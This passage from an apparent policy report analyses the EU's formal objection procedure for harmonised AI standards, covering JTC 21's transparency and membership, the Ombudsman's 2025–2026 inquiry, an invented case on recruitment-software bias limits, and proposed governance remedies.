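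Early discussion would help with faults that an expert can see in a draft. It would have helped less with a standard like EN 12620, whose text is more than twenty years old and where a test's weakness may become clear only after buildings crack. Orgalim's members benefit from the presumption of conformity, so they have an interest in fewer interruptions to it. The paper calls for binding deadlines for standardisation requests and citations, but not for decisions on objections.

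Orgalim also proposes letting standards bodies amend specific clauses of a multi-part standard without reopening the whole series. It presents this as a way to simplify revisions, but the change could also make objections easier to resolve, because a standards committee could fix a single faulty test without renegotiating everything else.

### Speed, grounds and outcomes

The four German decisions show most clearly how long the process takes. The Commission took about 13 months from the notice to decide on the floors and 23 months to decide on the tanks. Consultation accounts for little of this time, since the feedback period normally lasts four weeks and lasted about six for the lawnmower standard in December 2025. Technical assessment, committee meetings and drafting the decision presumably take up most of the time. A court case can then add three years or more.

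Where the grounds for an objection are known, the usual complaint is that the standard tests for a hazard poorly or not at all. The procedure suits such complaints because a government can cite the legal duty and the standard's clause, then show what the test misses. The medical device case was harder to resolve because the two sides disagreed about what the law required of a careful manufacturer, which laboratory results could not settle.

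The Commission kept all four citations that Germany contested in court, two of them with a restriction. These cases do not show that objectors usually lose. They are well documented because Germany sued over them, and a government that gets the restriction it asked for has no reason to go to court. A standards committee may also correct a fault while the Commission is still considering the objection, and the corrected standard then looks like any other new edition.

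## Is the procedure a weak democratic safeguard for AI standards?

The Commission has relied on formal objections to defend the way the EU makes AI standards. In late 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, asked the Commission whether the secrecy of JTC 21 allowed for democratic control. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) lists the right of Member States and Parliament to object among the safeguards. A year later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that Article 11 provides the control over standards after they are cited. It cited the article again when she asked whether the standards' impact on fundamental rights justified publishing more about who writes them.

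Critics consider this control too weak for standards that affect people's rights. The Ombudsman's inquiry is the fullest official examination of that dispute so far.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that because cited standards are part of EU law, the Commission must ensure that private bodies write them openly and with a fair balance of interests. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on policy. Under these rules, the Commission would publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

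Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions. In its January answers, the Commission had denied responsibility for the content of the standards and for how CEN and CENELEC write them. The opening letter, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, calls this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail. Anjinho also pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would be making both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk AI.

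In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting and check the result, but still left the technical content to the standards bodies. It rejected the expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, saying this would exclude the companies that build AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of their expertise. That is a good reason to allow members with conflicts, but not to keep their affiliations secret. The Commission also said it must refuse access to preparatory documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and it saw no overriding public interest in disclosure. It added that someone would have to assess how publishing the committee's membership and documents would affect the two organisations' business model.

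Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied on transparency. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to require more openness. She noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public has a right to see minutes and lists of participants.

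European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and AI standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made suggestions. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

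The Ombudsman's decision supports the Commission's defence of its review before citation. The summary of the decision does not mention formal objections, so it does not support the claim that Article 11 is an adequate control after citation. The finding of no maladministration means only that the Commission acted properly under the existing rules, which is consistent with the criticism that those rules are too weak.

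### Who sits on JTC 21

Nobody outside the process knows exactly who writes the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people involved in JTC 21 by searching LinkedIn and other online sources. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, or 55% together. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The method misses anyone who does not advertise their membership, and the researchers could not confirm every name. The Commission put the total at more than 200.

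The Commission's account has changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still had the majority. In February 2026 it cited results from a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed in between, and the result depends heavily on whether self-employed consultants count as independent. Outsiders cannot check the results because they are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

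A headcount is also a poor guide to influence. National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". The group says Microsoft employees regularly head at least three delegations. However, heads of delegation have to present the position their national body has agreed.

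Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on the risk management and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU funds both, along with two other organisations, to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation, but none of the four has a vote.

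A formal objection cannot correct an unbalanced committee, because it can be based only on a shortfall in the standard's text. But the procedure matters more if companies have strongly influenced both the draft and the national votes, because an objection may then be the first time that a government judges the standard in its own name.

### What objectors can see beforehand

CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part in their work. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted their code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. The longer passage that the Commission quoted to the Ombudsman is narrower. It concerns the use of information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure if participants consent. Some participants evidently read the rule more broadly. A member of a non-profit organisation told Corporate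 Europe Observatory that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform people about AI standards, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), refers readers who want details of a standard to their national standards body because ongoing projects are confidential.

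Critics conclude that potential objectors see too little of the drafting to act early. This argument is weak for governments, because their officials can follow the work through the national bodies, and the Commission has repeatedly urged them to do so. It is stronger for Parliament, which has no delegation in JTC 21.

Anyone can comment on the draft during the public enquiry, but the enquiry doesn't reveal which alternatives the committee rejected. If the experts had replaced a strict test for bias with a looser one, an objector could learn from the minutes what the looser one misses, and perhaps that some companies already considered the strict one feasible.

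### Who can object and who decides

Legal scholars pointed out in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, that Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards. It therefore cannot stop the citation of a standard, even one that determines in practice what the provider of a high-risk system has to do. The Act gives Parliament more power over the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, because the Commission must adopt a delegated act to add a use, and Parliament can block that act within a fixed period.

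One reply is that Parliament agreed to this arrangement when it passed the AI Act and can still challenge a citation in court. But the court would rule on whether the Commission acted lawfully, so a parliamentary majority that simply finds a standard too lenient has no way to impose its view.

A second weakness is that the Commission decides objections to standards it has already approved. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, seems to see a similar problem even before citation, since it would give the initial assessment to a separate board. The overlap is unusually large for AI standards because most of the Commission's observers in JTC 21 come from an AI Office unit that also supplies expertise for the assessment. The same officials could attend the drafting, comment on the text, help to approve it and later advise on an objection. Their involvement should improve the assessment before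 citation, but it also makes a fresh review after citation less likely.

Member States provide some check, because they can block a decision to maintain a citation, though they cannot remove the citation by vote. The courts provide another check. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Article 11 and actions for annulment as ways to ensure that standards match the law, and cites two of Germany's construction appeals, both of which Germany lost. These cases show that an objector can get a hearing in court, but are poor evidence that the courts will correct a weak standard.

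People affected by an AI system cannot file a formal objection, and neither can the organisations that represent them. Corporate Europe Observatory sees this lack of democratic accountability throughout the standards system. The Commission answers that any stakeholder can comment during the public enquiry and that it funds participation by societal organisations. Both help to improve a draft, but a rejected job applicant will usually discover a problem long after the enquiry has closed.

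### When the law leaves a value judgment open

An objector also has to show that the standard falls short of what the law requires, which is difficult if legislators did not settle how much bias or risk is too much.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights. Whether a system violates someone's rights depends on the circumstances, and in their view only a judge can decide it. They also note that the 2012 regulation's definition of technical specifications mentions health, safety and environmental protection, but not fundamental rights. They would still use standards to encourage good practice.

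Ho-Dac, a law professor and a volunteer expert on France's AI standards committee, disagrees about how much standards can do. The AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because they may infringe fundamental rights, so a standard for reducing those risks has to take rights into account. She thinks standards can also help engineers understand what the rights require. She accepts some criticisms of the current process and does not claim that it is good enough.

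Both positions leave some room for formal objections. If a standard on data omits a check that the Act requires, an objector can point to the omission without deciding how much unequal treatment is tolerable. But if the standard requires the check and lets the provider decide how much is tolerable, the objector has to find a limit in the Act, which may not contain one.

JTC 21's choices could make such disputes common. Its chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which can make it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the drafting, warned that a company could take every prescribed step against bias and still sell a system that causes harm.

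### Delay and deterrence

Commission staff have called the objection procedure too long and cumbersome. Its defenders can reply that the possibility of an objection makes drafters more careful. The standardisation request gives this some support, because in it the Commission cited the risk of later objections when it urged public authorities to join the work early.

There is little other evidence of deterrence. Governments have filed few objections compared with the number of harmonised standards, but this could be because drafters avoid serious faults or because governments find the procedure too troublesome. The drafters of AI standards also have a more immediate reason to be careful, because the European Commission can refuse to cite their work. The Commission says its observers in JTC 21 look for the faults that would prevent citation. The risk of refusal is probably a stronger incentive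 than a possible objection from a government years later.

### An invented case: who decides what risk is acceptable?

In an invented case, the Commission cites a standard on AI risk management on 1 March 2027. One clause requires providers to set, record and apply their own limit for acceptable risk to fundamental rights, with no minimum level of protection. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants sets its limit so that the software may shortlist women up to 15% less often than equally qualified men. If the software shortlists 400 of every 1,000 qualified men, it may shortlist as few as 340 of every 1,000 equally qualified women. A competitor with a similar product sets its limit at 2%, so its software must shortlist at least 392 women for the same 400 men. Both companies follow the standard. In April 2027 the Netherlands objects to the standard.

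The Netherlands' best argument is that Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and the competitor's product suggests that a much smaller gap is feasible. If the standard lets the first company stop at 15%, it requires less than the Act does. This is a defect under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, and it resembles the dispute over how much risk EN ISO 14971 let medical device manufacturers leave in place.

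The objection is much weaker if another clause already requires providers to reduce the risk as far as feasible before they apply their own limit. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but gives no figure. In that case, the Commission could say that the standard leaves open only what the legislators left open, and that a single figure would make no sense for systems as different as recruitment software and exam scoring.

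The Netherlands could answer that a presumption of conformity is worth little if each company chooses the limit it has to meet. It could also point to the Commission's checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but the checklist guides the assessment before citation, while an objection under Article 11 has to rest on the legislation. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by stating that the standard does not cover whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard would then give no presumption on that point, so there would be no basis for an objection to it.

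If the Commission agreed with the Netherlands, it could withdraw the citation, but it would more likely restrict it, for example by stating that the clause gives no presumption that the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers could still rely on the rest of the standard, but would have to justify their limits themselves. Neither company would learn from the restriction whether 15%, 2% or some other figure is right. National authorities and courts would have to work that out case by case, unless the Commission adopted common specifications.

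Until the Commission decides, both companies keep the presumption, but a market surveillance authority can still act if it can prove that the software breaches the Act. A rejected applicant can also still sue under equality law, because the presumption concerns only the AI Act.

If the decision took 13 months, as with the German floor standards, it would come in May 2028, five months after the rules for recruitment software start to apply. If it took 23 months, as with the fuel tanks, it would come in March 2029. In this example, the government spots the problem within weeks of citation. If it waited for evidence from real job applicants, the decision would come much later.

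### Proposed remedies

BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes a Standardisation Scrutiny Board to assess draft harmonised standards. Its assessment would inform the decision on whether a draft complies with the Commission's request, EU law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and whether the drafters followed procedural rules. This would reduce the Commission's role in judging its own work and catch some faults before companies rely on a standard. Because the board would check procedure, it could also deal with complaints about the drafting process that Article 11 excludes. Where the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, the board would still have to take a view, so its membership would matter a great deal.

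BEUC also wants free access to harmonised standards, free participation for civil society groups in national standards bodies, and public money for national stakeholder organisations. These changes would help affected people influence a standard and prepare a complaint to a government, but would not allow those people to file an objection themselves.

The disclosure rules that Corporate Europe Observatory wants would address the secrecy of the drafting. Publishing affiliations and consultants' clients would be easiest, since the Commission's worry about excluding industry does not apply. Publishing working documents is harder because CEN and CENELEC's members earn money from selling standards, and a late draft can be close to the final standard.

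To deal with value judgments, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, suggests that the Commission use common specifications for safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards fail to address. In the invented case, the Commission, rather than a private committee, could set an upper limit on unequal shortlisting in recruitment software and answer for it politically. But Parliament has no express right to object to common specifications, so this remedy could make Parliament's position worse.

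The institute also suggests that a proposed AI benchmarking institute take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. Better tests would measure the gap between men and women and how far providers can reduce it, giving an objector evidence of what is technically feasible. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls more generally for independent and participatory oversight of the standards and the assessments companies carry out under them.

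Parliament cannot veto the citation of a standard, and the Commission has no deadline for deciding objections. Legislators could let Parliament block the citation of standards that affect fundamental rights, as it can already block delegated acts, and they could require the Commission to decide objections within a fixed time. A veto could leave companies without a standard for longer, and some would have to interpret the Act on their own. A deadline would burden companies much less, and legislators could add one to the new Standardisation Regulation they are now negotiating.
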